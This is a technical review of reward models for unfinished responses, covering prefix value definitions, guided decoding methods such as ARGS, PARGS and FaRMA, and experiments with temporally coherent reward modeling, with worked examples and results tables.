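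This confusion cannot arise if a single policy wrote all the responses and sampled each token based only on the prefix. The change in value then measures the effect of choosing that token instead of sampling one from the policy, when the same policy writes the rest of the response. Preference data often come from several models, so coherent scores for such data mix these effects with clues about which model wrote the response.

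### Mean, best case and exponential average

The stopping rule also shows a limit of scoring a prefix by its mean final reward. Suppose success earns 1, stopping earns 0.5, and the current chance of success is 0.4, but the next step will reveal whether that chance is 0.8 or 0, with equal probability. The rule stops now and earns 0.5. Waiting one step and continuing only if the chance is 0.8 earns 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 on average. The value of 0.4 is correct if the model always finishes, but it leaves out the option to stop later. Davidov and colleagues account for this when they compare their rule with methods that check at one fixed position, which can beat it when a poor start may still recover.

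The same issue arises whenever something will choose among the continuations. Suppose the final score after prefix A is 3 or 1 with equal probability, while the final score after prefix B is 6 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise.

| Way of scoring the prefix | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1.2 | A |
| Expected best of two continuations | 2.5 | 2.16 | A |
| Expected best of three continuations | 2.75 | 2.93 | B |
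| Best possible continuation | 3 | 6 | B |
| Exponential average, β = 10 | 2.05 | 1.52 | A |
| Exponential average, β = 1 | 2.43 | 4.40 | B |

According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the mean is the right choice when a search commits to one prefix and returns a single completion drawn from it. If the search collects several completions and then selects among them, the value of extending a prefix depends on what the search has already found. Once it has a response that scores 3, another completion of A cannot improve the result, but a completion of B raises the best score by 3 with probability 0.2, for an expected gain of 0.6.

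Rashid and colleagues make the case for the best possible continuation. In their example, one prefix leads to 6 or −6 with equal probability, while another always leads to 4. The means are 0 and 4, so a value model prefers the second prefix even though only the first can lead to the best response. They propose to replace the average over next tokens with a maximum:

V(prefix) = max over next tokens of V(prefix + token)

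They prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, a prefix that can lead to the best response scores at least as high as any other. Whether that is desirable depends on how the response will be completed. If the same model will write the rest and nobody will check it, the prefix that might lead to −6 is a poor choice.

The maximum is also more sensitive to errors. Suppose two next tokens are both truly worth 0, and the model's estimate of each is independently too high or too low by 1, with equal probability. The mean of the two estimates has an expected value of 0, but the larger estimate has an expected value of 0.5. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, many of which never follow a given prefix in the training data. And if almost any prefix could be continued into a good response, for instance by retracting it and starting again, best-case scores would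 hardly differ between prefixes.

In a summarisation test, text steered by their best-case model earned an average reward of 2.05, compared with 1.15 for a method that used means. The two methods also differed in architecture and training data, so using the maximum instead of the mean may not explain the whole gap.

Between the mean and the maximum lies the exponential average:

V(prefix) = β log E[e^(final score / β) | prefix]

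The exponential gives high scores extra weight. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prove that the result lies between the mean and the best case. It approaches the mean as β grows and the best case as β shrinks. For prefixes A and B, the preference switches when β is slightly below 4.

This average comes from the KL-penalised objective. The policy that maximises it gives each complete response the probability π_ref(y | x)e^(r/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Adding up the probabilities of all responses that share a prefix gives

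π\*(prefix) = π_ref(prefix) × E[e^(r/β) | prefix] / Z

with the expectation taken over the reference model's continuations. Dividing by π_ref(prefix), taking the logarithm and multiplying by β shows that β log(π\*(prefix) / π_ref(prefix)) is the exponential average minus β log Z, a constant for each prompt. A language model trained with such log-probability ratios as its rewards therefore provides prefix scores without a separate value network.

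In the example about 91, with β = 1, the exponential averages are 3.27 for the prompt, 3.72 for "No" and 1.33 for "Yes", compared with means of 1.8, 3 and 0. Subtracting the prompt's exponential average from each answer's gives the token rewards that direct preference optimization would assign, +0.45 for "No" and −1.94 for "Yes". These scores have a different coherence property, since e^(V/β) is a martingale under the reference model, although V is not. *From r to Q* shows that the resulting drift is negative when the reference model writes, with a token's log-ratio reward averaging −β times the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. In the example, the first step averages 0.6 × 0.45 − 0.4 × 1.94 = −0.51, whereas an ordinary advantage would average zero.

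Yuan, Li and colleagues call their prefix score an "exact expectation" of the final reward, but their formula is the exponential average, which equals the mean only in the limit of large β or when the outcome is certain. They also argue that this score should be more accurate than the mean or the maximum over sampled continuations, because sampled means miss rare successes and sampled maxima are too high. But a sampled mean, though noisy, is an unbiased estimate of the sampling policy's own value, so the argument works only if the target is the value for a more capable policy.

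The formula is also true for any pair of language models, trained or not, if the final reward is defined as their log-probability ratio. It guarantees that prefix scores are consistent with final scores, but not that the final scores reflect quality.

In *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) use the exponential average to train a policy without a critic. For each prompt, they sample a group of responses and weight each by e^(r/β). They then train the model so that its exponentiated prefix values are in the same proportions as these weights. If the group contains each of the four responses about 91 once, the target shares with β = 1 are 86, 2, 0 and 12 per cent. Responses with the same prefix share one value for it, so over many groups that value has to reflect all their outcomes.

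With unlimited data and model capacity, this provably recovers the exponential average up to a constant that can differ between prompts and between prefix lengths. The constant does not affect the ranking of equally long prefixes of different responses to the same prompt, which is enough to determine the best policy. By itself, such a value function could not show how much a token changed the score, because the prefixes before and after the token differ in length. Expressing the value through the policy's own probabilities, which must sum to 1, removes this ambiguity. The proof uses the raw weights, but the implementation divides them by the group's total for stability, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the implementation.

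The right average depends on which policy will write the rest of the response. Suppose the reference model starts with A or B equally often and β = 1. The best KL-penalised policy starts with B 88 per cent of the time, because it also controls what follows and, after B, reaches the score of 6 in 99 per cent of cases. Using the mean score of each opening in the same formula would choose B only 31 per cent of the time. Choosing B this rarely would be sensibly cautious if the reference model were going to finish the response.

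Policy-gradient training is a middle case. Each update needs the mean under the current policy, which favours A. If the policy gets better at finishing B, B's mean rises and later updates can favour it. But the policy may stop sampling B before that happens.

### Averaging scores or win probabilities

Another way to train prefix scores on preferences is to treat the beginning of a preferred response as preferred to the beginning of the rejected one. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) do this in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* by applying the Bradley-Terry loss to prefixes. They show that, in the ideal case, the difference between two prefix scores gives the probability that the first prefix's full response beats the second's. That probability is an average of win probabilities, whereas Nikulkov's condition averages scores.

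The results differ because the function σ that turns scores into probabilities is curved. Suppose a prefix leads to a final score of 4 or 0 with equal probability, and the other response scores 0. The mean score is 2, which implies a win probability of σ(2) = 88 per cent. The actual probability is the average of σ(4) = 98 per cent and σ(0) = 50 per cent, which is 74 per cent. A score of 1.05 would imply that probability. In this example, the difference between coherent scores gives the expected lead correctly but overstates the probability of winning.

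The two methods can also rank prefixes differently. This uncertain prefix has a higher mean than one that always leads to a reward of 1.5, but it beats the response that scores 0 only 74 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the certain prefix.

One number per prefix may not be enough to match every win probability. Scores of 1.5 for the certain prefix and 1.05 for the uncertain one fit their comparisons with the response that scores 0. Under these scores, the uncertain prefix would beat the certain one 39 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 55 per cent. The property that Rashid and colleagues prove for prefixes can therefore hold exactly only when the averaged probabilities fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Mean scores always exist, which is a practical argument for Nikulkov's condition.

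Means have a weakness, however, because they depend on the spacing of the scores as well as their order. Hariri and colleagues note that picking the highest-scoring response gives the same result after any transformation that preserves order, while rules based on averages can change. Squaring the final scores of prefixes A and B keeps every finished response in the same order, but the means change from 2 and 1.2 to 5 and 7.2, so B now ranks above A. The Bradley-Terry model fixes the spacing by assuming that a given difference in score always means the same odds of being preferred. If labellers' choices do not follow that formula, the order of two prefixes' means may partly reflect the formula rather than anyone's preferences. Scores for correct and incorrect answers avoid this problem, since the mean of a reward that is 1 or 0 is the probability of success.

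## Observation: how ordinary reward models score unfinished responses

The preference loss does not constrain a reward model's scores for unfinished responses, but those scores may still be useful. The model uses the same weights at every position, so if it can tell good finished answers from bad ones, it may also be able to distinguish good partial answers from bad ones. Studies have produced conflicting results on how well this works.

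### Accuracy at the halfway point

Nikulkov trained seven ordinary reward models as baselines, six from the Qwen3 family of language models and one from Llama 3.1. The data were about 80,000 preference pairs from the public Skywork collection, with a tenth kept for testing. In the table, final accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the preferred response scores higher at the last token, and middle accuracy is the same share at the halfway token. The step column gives the average squared change in score from one token to the next, and the last column gives the average squared gap between a token's score and the final score.

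| Base model (billions of parameters) | Final accuracy | Middle accuracy | Squared step | Squared gap to final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6) | 83.9% | 48.0% | 5.35 | 10.70 |
| Qwen3 (1.7) | 86.5% | 52.3% | 3.91 | 6.22 |
| Qwen3 (4) | 90.3% | 50.4% | 8.12 | 20.58 |
| Qwen3 (8) | 90.3% | 52.0% | 4.27 | 10.68 |
| Qwen3 (14) | 93.2% | 60.1% | 1.79 | 5.16 |
| Qwen3 (32) | 93.5% | 60.1% | 0.99 | 2.10 |
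| Llama 3.1 (8) | 92.6% | 51.1% | 9.18 | 13.62 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so five of the seven models are close to chance halfway through a response. Small differences between them mean little, because a Llama baseline elsewhere in the same paper has a middle accuracy of 53.4 per cent instead of 51.1. That gap is larger than the sampling error, which is about 0.6 points with about 8,000 test pairs. The two largest models do better and have smaller jumps, possibly because of their size, although Nikulkov also trained them with smaller batches.

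The Llama model's score typically jumps by about 3 points from one token to the next. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 3-point difference between finished responses means 20-to-1 odds that people prefer the higher-scoring one. Most of these jumps cancel out, whereas a coherent model's changes are uncorrelated and therefore accumulate. If a coherent model's changes were about equally large throughout a 100-token response, the average squared gap between the intermediate scores and the final score would be about 50 times the average squared step. For these seven models the ratio is only 1.5 to 2.9, which suggests that most of the movement is noise.

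The pattern also appears with other preference data. Nikulkov trained Llama reward models on two datasets besides Skywork and tested each model on all three. Middle accuracy stayed between 48.9 and 53.8 per cent in all nine combinations of training and test data. The model trained and tested on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies, had a final accuracy of 72.2 per cent and a middle accuracy of 53.3 per cent.

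Nikulkov's coherence penalties raised middle accuracy on the Skywork data to as much as 88.9 per cent, so the low middle accuracy of ordinary reward models is not simply due to the first half of a response revealing little about the whole.

A half-finished solution to a mathematics problem can also help predict whether the final answer will be correct. *PS-PPO* (2026) had the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solve problems from the MATH-500 test set, then cut each solution in half and had the model complete the first half 32 times. For 73 per cent of the problems, at least four in five completions were correct. Among solutions that had originally ended correctly, 17 per cent fell below that rate when cut at the halfway point, and 7 per cent did when cut at the three-quarter point. Some of this predictability comes from easy problems, which a model can solve from almost any reasonable beginning.

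### Negative scores before the end token

Two years before Nikulkov's paper, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reported in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* that reward model scores before the end-of-sequence token were almost always negative. They found this while reproducing OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts, using reward models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The pattern held regardless of which policy wrote the summary or which reward model scored it.

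In one summary, the first six tokens scored between −4.47 and −7.04. Over the closing words "leave me alone?", the score rose from −4.63 to 0.24, and the end token scored 0.65. The researchers had shifted the scores to make human-written summaries average 0, so an expected final score of −5 would be strangely low for a policy they had trained to score well.

A constant offset cancels between two prefixes of the same length, so it would not affect middle accuracy. But it matters when developers initialize a critic with the reward model's weights, as Huang and colleagues did. Near-chance middle accuracy is a separate problem, because the reward model ranks the prefixes wrongly about half the time.

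Huang and colleagues consider the reward undefined for a summary without an end token. During policy training, they give any such summary a fixed reward of −1, which also encourages the policy to finish within the length limit.

### Higher accuracy at natural boundaries

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*. Their method steers a language model without changing its weights. The language model writes a short segment, an ordinary reward model scores the whole text so far, and the method either keeps the segment or has the language model write a new one.

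To find the end of a segment, the method tracks the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of the language model's uncertainty. Language models tend to be confident in the middle of a phrase and less certain about how the next one will start. A segment ends when the entropy reaches a set threshold, or after about 32 tokens. The researchers recommend a threshold that divides each response into 5 to 10 segments. If the text so far scores r and the required score is τ, the method keeps the segment with probability

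min(1, e^((r − τ)/β))

With their setting of β = 0.7, a segment that leaves the score 1 point short has a 24 per cent chance of staying.

Li and colleagues tested how well a Llama 7B reward model could judge such prefixes, using pairs from HH-RLHF. The model picked the preferred response more often when they cut the text at these boundaries than at fixed lengths, and it was nearly as accurate as on full responses. Prefix scores also correlated more strongly with final scores. A second reward model gave similar results on another dataset. The researchers conclude that at these boundaries an ordinary reward model approximates the value function of the language model that writes the text.

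Their own data do not fully support that conclusion. They found that longer prefixes score higher on average, and their method raises τ as the text grows to allow for this. A true value function has no such trend. Accuracy and correlation at a given length cannot detect the trend, because adding a constant to every score at that length changes neither measure. The tests therefore support the ranking of prefixes, but not the values themselves.

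### Do the findings conflict?

One difference is that Nikulkov's halfway token can fall in the middle of a phrase, whereas Li and colleagues cut at natural boundaries. They used the same reward model for both kinds of cut, so their comparison is good evidence that the position matters. The entropy rule seems less important. When they ended segments at full stops instead, the average reward rose from 12.17 to 13.44 and GPT-4's rating of the responses from 7.66 to 7.80, although the language model generated 55 per cent more tokens.

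However, natural boundaries are not always necessary. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports results for blocks of fixed size, using 50 prompts from HH-RLHF and a reward model based on DeBERTa, a relatively small language model. The correlation between partial and final scores was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. If there are no ties, partial and final scores put 71 per cent of pairs in the same order after one block and 92 per cent after three.

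The way the reward model receives the prefix may explain part of the difference. DeBERTa processes text in both directions, so the prefix has to go in as a separate text, just like a finished response. The networks in Nikulkov's study process text only from left to right, so they compute the same score for a token whether or not more text follows it. Submitting the prefix alone would therefore change nothing unless the software also added an end token. These networks were trained to give their score at an end token, which an unfinished prefix doesn't contain.

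A complete sentence, by contrast, can resemble a short finished response, especially if the reward model was trained on responses without a special end token. The model may then score the prefix as a complete answer. In the example about whether 91 is prime, "Yes" scores −2 as a complete answer but has a value of 0 as a beginning. The two scores will often agree, because a good opening is usually also a decent short answer. This could explain the good results at sentence ends, but it would also mean that the scores are wrong for openings that the policy usually corrects.

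The studies also use different measures. Middle accuracy compares two responses to the same prompt, while a correlation calculated across many prompts can be high just because some prompts lead to higher scores than others. Suppose the final score is the sum of a prompt effect with variance 9 and a response effect with variance 1. If the prefix score is the same prompt effect plus unrelated noise with variance 1, the correlation is 0.9, but the prefix score would pick the better of two responses to one prompt only half the time. The accuracy results of Li and colleagues avoid this problem because they also compare responses to the same prompt.

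In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model with human judgement of partial summaries. Two people chose the summary that looked more promising from each pair. The reward model agreed with them 50 per cent of the time when the summaries stopped at a quarter of their length, 43 per cent at half, 50 per cent at three-quarters, and 80 per cent when the summaries were complete. There were only ten pairs at each length before ties were removed, so these figures are weak evidence.

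The results are compatible because an ordinary reward model can rank self-contained beginnings fairly well and still produce erratic scores at most other tokens. The choice of dataset cannot be the whole explanation, because Nikulkov's middle accuracy was also near chance on HH-RLHF. A direct test would use one reward model and one set of pairs to compare arbitrary cuts with sentence ends, with and without an added end token. Good rankings at sentence ends would be enough to choose between partial responses, but calculating each token's advantage requires reliable scores at every position.

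### Choosing tokens with an ordinary reward model

Some methods for steering text do use the score at every token. One of them is ARGS, which Khanov and colleagues introduced in 2024. At each step, it takes the language model's most likely next tokens and gives each a combined score:

log π_ref(token | prefix) + β r(prefix + token)

It then adds the token with the highest combined score to the text. A variant instead samples a token with probability proportional to the exponential of its combined score.

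Suppose the policy in the example about 91 starts with "No" 60 per cent of the time and "Yes" 40 per cent. With β = 1 and coherent scores of 3 and 0, the sampling variant would choose "No" 97 per cent of the time. With scores of −50 and 12, which fit the preferences equally well, it would almost always choose "Yes". Rashid and colleagues emphasise another possibility, which is that every unfinished prefix scores 0 and the reward model therefore has no influence until the last token.

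Scores like those Huang and colleagues found could also make responses too short. If unfinished prefixes score about −5 and finished responses about 0, then with β = 1 the reward term multiplies the odds of stopping immediately by e^5, or about 150.

ARGS did better in practice than these possibilities suggest. Rashid and colleagues used it to guide GPT-2 Large in summarising Reddit posts, and a full-response reward model gave the guided summaries an average score of 1.57, compared with −0.11 for unguided ones. The ordinary reward model's scores were therefore probably not pure noise. But some of the gain may have come from how tokens were chosen, since ARGS always took the top-scoring token while the unguided model sampled at random. In an English-German translation test where the unguided model also took its top token, ARGS scored 29.4 for quality and the unguided model scored 31.7, a difference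 well within the margin of error.

### Training a separate value function

Researchers had already trained models specifically to score prefixes. In 2023, Deng and Raffel used a squared loss to turn a reward model for full responses into one for partial responses. In Mudgal and colleagues' controlled decoding (2024), the base language model completes many prefixes and an ordinary reward model scores the results. A separate network then uses Monte Carlo learning to predict the final score from the prefix. Han and colleagues' value-augmented sampling (2024) also learns from the base model's responses but uses temporal-difference learning.

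Both 2024 methods are meant to predict the expected final score, which is also the target in Nikulkov's coherence condition. Their continuation policy is clear because the base model writes all the completions, but developers have to generate new completions and retrain the value network whenever they change the base model. Nikulkov instead trains a single network on the responses already in the preference data.

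In experiments by Rashid and colleagues, controlled decoding did worse than ARGS with an ordinary reward model. Its average reward on the Reddit summaries was 0.32, compared with 1.57 for ARGS, and it was slightly behind on two dialogue and instruction datasets. Performance also depends on how well the value network learned and on the choice of β, so these results show that the right training target is not enough, but not that expected final scores are a bad guide.

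### Training the reward model on prefixes

As a remedy, Rashid and colleagues propose applying the Bradley-Terry loss to prefixes of equal length. Individual labels will often be wrong, for example when two responses have the same first sentence, but the errors average out with enough data. The researchers used a random sample of prefixes to limit computation. On the summarisation task, a sample 1.5 times the size of the original dataset gave an average reward of 2.32, and a sample three times the size gave 2.23.

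The resulting method, PARGS, samples each next token with probability proportional to π_ref(token | prefix) × e^(βr). Each prefix length has its own reward and its own optimal policy, and PARGS samples from a ratio of the policies for two neighbouring lengths. It does not sample from the policy that RLHF would produce from finished responses, because doing so exactly would require a sum over every possible continuation.

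On the summaries, PARGS earned a reward of 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS and 2.41 for a model trained with PPO. GPT-4 preferred the PARGS summary to the ARGS one 73 per cent of the time. The advantage over ARGS was smaller on the other two datasets. On HH-RLHF, PARGS earned −0.88 and ARGS −0.97, which is not a statistically significant difference, and picking the best of ten complete responses earned 0.17. On UltraFeedback, GPT-4 preferred PARGS in 42 per cent of cases and ARGS in 35 per cent.

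Rashid and colleagues later criticised their own remedy in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*. Suppose prefix A can lead to the best response, but the data also contain two poor responses that start with A. A mediocre response that starts with prefix B loses to the best response and beats both poor ones, so A wins only one of its three comparisons with B. The learned scores then satisfy σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1/3, which puts A 0.69 points below B. Adding more comparisons in which A has a poor ending would lower its score further, even though the preferences between full responses stayed the same.

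Whether this is an error depends on how the text will be completed, as does the choice between mean and best-case scores. The researchers instead use the best-case score, in a method called FaRMA. FaRMA also scores every possible next token in one pass through the network, whereas ARGS and PARGS need a separate pass for each candidate.

The second paper compares the methods on Reddit summaries and HH-RLHF dialogue. The rewards below have standard errors between 0.12 and 0.19.

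| Method | Source of the prefix scores | Summary reward | Dialogue reward | Minutes for 100 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | none | 0.98 | 1.18 | 2 |
| ARGS | ordinary reward model, at every token | 1.46 | 1.41 | 32 |
| Cascade Reward Sampling | ordinary reward model, at segment ends | 1.73 | 1.92 | 17 |
| PARGS | reward model trained on prefixes | 1.56 | 1.63 | 31 |
| Controlled decoding | separate value network | 1.15 | 1.24 | 29 |
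| FaRMA | best-case reward model | 2.05 | 1.80 | 5 |

The advantage of PARGS over ARGS is small compared with the standard errors, so this comparison gives little support for training on prefixes in this way. Cascade Reward Sampling, which uses an ordinary reward model at segment ends, did at least as well as PARGS in about half the time. But its responses were less varied. Among ten responses to each dialogue prompt, the average textual overlap was 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 without guidance.

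### Gains that another reward model does not confirm

A method can also earn a high reward by exploiting errors in the reward model that guides it. Li and colleagues provide a check on this by scoring the same kinds of responses with a second reward model. They also asked GPT-4 to rate responses from 1 to 10.

| Base model | Method | Guiding reward model | Second reward model | GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
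| Llama 7B | Unguided | 5.80 | 1.58 | 5.26 |
| Llama 7B | ARGS | 7.85 | 2.94 | 5.82 |
| Llama 7B | Cascade Reward Sampling | 8.30 | 3.89 | 6.28 |
| Mistral 7B | Unguided | 5.05 | 6.05 | 7.05 |
| Mistral 7B | ARGS | 8.85 | 2.05 | 7.57 |
| Mistral 7B | Cascade Reward Sampling | 12.49 | 6.14 | 7.65 |

With Llama, all three measures improved. With Mistral, Cascade Reward Sampling more than doubled the guiding model's score but barely changed the second model's. ARGS raised the guiding model's score but lowered the second model's by 4 points. GPT-4 still preferred the guided responses, so the disagreement may be partly due to errors in the second model's scoring. Even so, the guiding model's score clearly overstates the improvement.

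## Experiment: training reward models on preferences to score every prefix

Nikulkov combines the Bradley-Terry loss with both coherence penalties in a method called Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM).

### The loss

Let r_k be the score after token k of a response, and r_K the score at the end-of-sequence token. The lookahead penalty adds up the squared gaps between the earlier scores and the final one:

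L_LA = Σ (r_k − sg[r_K])²

The smoothness penalty does the same for neighbouring scores:

L_sm = Σ (r_k − sg[r_{k+1}])²

Both sums cover every token of the response except the last, and sg marks the stop-gradient, which holds the later score fixed. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the total loss is

L = L_BT + 0.1 × [L_sm(w) + L_sm(l)] + 0.01 × [L_LA(w) + L_LA(l)]

The lookahead penalty is a form of Monte Carlo learning and the smoothness penalty is a form of temporal-difference learning, with the model's own final score in place of an observed reward.

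Suppose the preferred response has four tokens with scores of 0, 3, 1 and 4, and the rejected one has three tokens with scores of 1, −1 and 0.

| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 9 + 4 + 9 = 22 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Lookahead penalty | 16 + 1 + 9 = 26 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Weighted sum | 2.2 + 0.26 = 2.46 | 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.52 |

The final scores differ by 4, so the Bradley-Terry loss is only 0.02. The total loss is 3.00, and almost all of it comes from the erratic scores in the middle.

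The second score of the preferred response is 3. The lookahead penalty pulls it up towards the final score of 4, while the smoothness penalty pulls it down towards the third score of 1. The smoothness penalty has ten times the weight, so the two balance at (10 × 1 + 4) / 11 = 1.27. The second score therefore falls at first, even though the response ends well. But the third score is also rising towards 4, which raises the target for the second score.

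Even with small weights, the penalties can be large because the formulas sum the gaps over all tokens. If every score in a 500-token response differs from the final score by 1, the weighted lookahead penalty is 5, compared with a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.69 for a model that gives both responses the same score.

The penalties start at the first token of the response, so they do not constrain the score for the prompt alone. Adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt also leaves the whole loss unchanged, so the loss does not directly make scores comparable between prompts.

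### Accuracy on held-out preferences

Nikulkov trained TCRM on the same Skywork pairs as the ordinary reward models and held out the same tenth for testing. Each model was trained for one pass through the data, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens, and the penalty weights were the same at every model size.

Two other methods serve as comparisons. ImplicitPRM, from Yuan, Li and colleagues, uses the log-probability ratio between two language models as the score. TC-λ, from text classification, trains each score towards a weighted average of later scores. Each cell in the table gives final accuracy and then middle accuracy, in per cent.

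| Base model (billions of parameters) | Ordinary | TCRM | TC-λ | ImplicitPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6) | 83.9 / 48.0 | 84.2 / 63.5 | 84.0 / 52.6 | 78.2 / 73.6 |
| Qwen3 (1.7) | 86.5 / 52.3 | 86.5 / 57.6 | 86.5 / 54.9 | 79.8 / 75.3 |
| Qwen3 (4) | 90.3 / 50.4 | 89.7 / 78.1 | 89.7 / 64.5 | 83.3 / 78.0 |
| Qwen3 (8) | 90.3 / 52.0 | 90.4 / 74.3 | 90.0 / 62.0 | 83.0 / 77.8 |
| Qwen3 (14) | 93.2 / 60.1 | 93.6 / 88.7 | 92.5 / 86.3 | 83.4 / 79.7 |
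| Qwen3 (32) | 93.5 / 60.1 | 93.6 / 88.9 | not reported | 82.6 / 78.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 92.6 / 51.1 | 92.5 / 84.7 | 92.3 / 71.7 | 84.4 / 79.8 |

TCRM hardly changes final accuracy. The largest difference from the ordinary model is 0.6 points, and two Llama models that Nikulkov trained with TCRM on these data differ from each other by 0.4.

Middle accuracy rises in every case. Llama gains 33.6 points, but the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model gains only 5.3 and then scores below the smallest model. At 32 billion parameters, the gain is 28.8 points, from 60.1 per cent for the ordinary model to 88.9 per cent, although the paper's abstract describes the improvement as starting from 50 per cent.

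Larger models generally do better, though size may not be the only reason. The two largest models trained with batches of 16 pairs instead of 32, so they received about 4,300 updates instead of 2,200. That change coincides with the jump from 74.3 to 88.7 per cent. Llama, which has 8 billion parameters and used the larger batch, also scores 10 points higher than the Qwen model of the same size. Nikulkov tested different penalty weights only on Llama, so other weights might suit the small Qwen models better.

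ImplicitPRM has a higher middle accuracy than TCRM at 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and the two are level at 4 billion. Its final accuracy is 6 to 11 points below that of the ordinary models. It might do better with more tuning, since Nikulkov had to train it with different software after the first proved unstable. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) argues that this kind of training constrains only the total for a whole response and leaves the credit for each step "weakly identified". Even so, ImplicitPRM's middle accuracy of 74 to 80 per cent is far above that of ordinary reward models.

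Of the other methods that keep final accuracy, TC-λ comes closest to TCRM. It trails TCRM by 2 to 14 points at the halfway token, and the gaps are smallest for the models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters.

### What each penalty contributes

Nikulkov also trained Llama models with one penalty at a time. The cells again give final and middle accuracy. The lookahead penalty has a stop-gradient on the final score in the "detached" version but not in the "attached" version.

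| Weight | Smoothness only | Lookahead only, detached | Lookahead only, attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6 / 53.4 | 92.6 / 53.4 | 92.6 / 53.4 |
| 0.003 | 92.6 / 55.0 | 92.4 / 65.6 | 92.8 / 65.9 |
| 0.01 | 92.4 / 55.3 | 92.7 / 77.9 | 92.6 / 77.8 |
| 0.03 | 92.4 / 56.1 | 92.0 / 80.3 | 92.3 / 82.0 |
| 0.1 | 92.4 / 61.1 | 88.3 / 66.8 | 90.8 / 81.3 |
| 0.3 | 92.3 / 67.1 | 88.4 / 73.5 | 89.4 / 72.8 |
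| 1 | 91.9 / 75.5 | 72.8 / 68.4 | 83.8 / 70.5 |
| 3 | 91.5 / 82.1 | 79.7 / 65.4 | 83.6 / 81.0 |

At the weights used in the main experiment, the lookahead penalty alone raises middle accuracy to 77.9 per cent, compared with 61.1 per cent for the smoothness penalty alone. One likely reason is that the smoothness penalty has to pass the final score back one token at a time. Using both penalties gives 84.7 per cent, about 7 points more than lookahead alone.

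Smoothness alone can reach 82.1 per cent, but only at a weight of 3 and with a loss of about one point in final accuracy. Strong lookahead penalties reduce final accuracy much more. Small differences in the table may not be reliable, because some results are erratic. With detached targets, for example, final accuracy is 72.8 per cent at a weight of 1 and 79.7 per cent at a weight of 3.

Attached targets give higher final accuracy than detached targets at six of the seven non-zero weights, and accuracy 0.1 points lower at the other. This contradicts Nikulkov's stated reason for detaching the targets, which is that attached targets reduce final accuracy faster.

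The table captions are probably right, although swapped captions would explain the contradiction. When the targets are attached, the optimiser can close a gap by moving either score, so the gaps should be smaller. As expected, at a weight of 1, the average squared gap to the final score is 0.04 in the results labelled attached and 0.23 in those labelled detached. The theoretical reason for the stop-gradient remains, but these experiments do not show a practical benefit. At the weight of 0.01 used in the main models, detaching the targets makes almost no difference.

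The same appendix describes the main models as a mix of three penalties, although the paper defines only two and lists only two weights.

### Transfer to other preference data

To see whether the scores work on other data, Nikulkov trained a separate Llama model with TCRM on each of three datasets and tested each model on all three. The table cells show final and middle accuracy.

| Training data | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Skywork | Tested on UltraFeedback |
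|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 72.5 / 66.1 | 73.4 / 66.5 | 72.4 / 66.7 |
| Skywork | 62.6 / 58.0 | 92.1 / 84.6 | 75.4 / 71.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 56.5 / 54.5 | 83.1 / 71.4 | 81.9 / 76.1 |

Middle accuracy is higher than for the ordinary models in all nine combinations. The change in final accuracy ranges from −1.6 to +3.7 points, with the largest gain for the model trained on Skywork and tested on UltraFeedback.

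Nikulkov concludes that middle accuracy transfers about as well as final accuracy, which is roughly true, but not in every case. On the Skywork test pairs, a model trained on UltraFeedback scores 9.0 points lower in final accuracy and 13.2 points lower in middle accuracy than one trained on Skywork. A larger drop at the halfway token makes sense, because a coherent score also depends on how the responses in the training data tend to continue. The model trained on Skywork is 58.0 per cent accurate on the first halves of HH-RLHF responses, little better than chance.

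### What the first half of a response gives away

The largest TCRM picks the preferred response 88.9 per cent of the time from the first half of each response and 93.6 per cent from the full text. One possible explanation for the small gap is that the preferred and rejected responses come from different language models. A reward model could then learn to recognise each language model's style, which is visible from the first lines.

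Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, describe how they assembled the data from existing collections.

| Subset | Pairs | Authors of the responses | Source of the preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four collections) | 59,539 | one Llama model per collection | ArmoRM, a reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | people and six language models | people |
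| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | eight language models | people |

Nikulkov used a later version with about 77,000 pairs, from which Liu and colleagues had removed about 5,000 Magpie pairs because the pairs' prompts overlapped with a benchmark.

For each Magpie prompt, a single model wrote five responses. The pair consists of the response that ArmoRM scored highest and the one it scored lowest. Both responses have the same author, so recognising the author doesn't help to tell which one scored higher.

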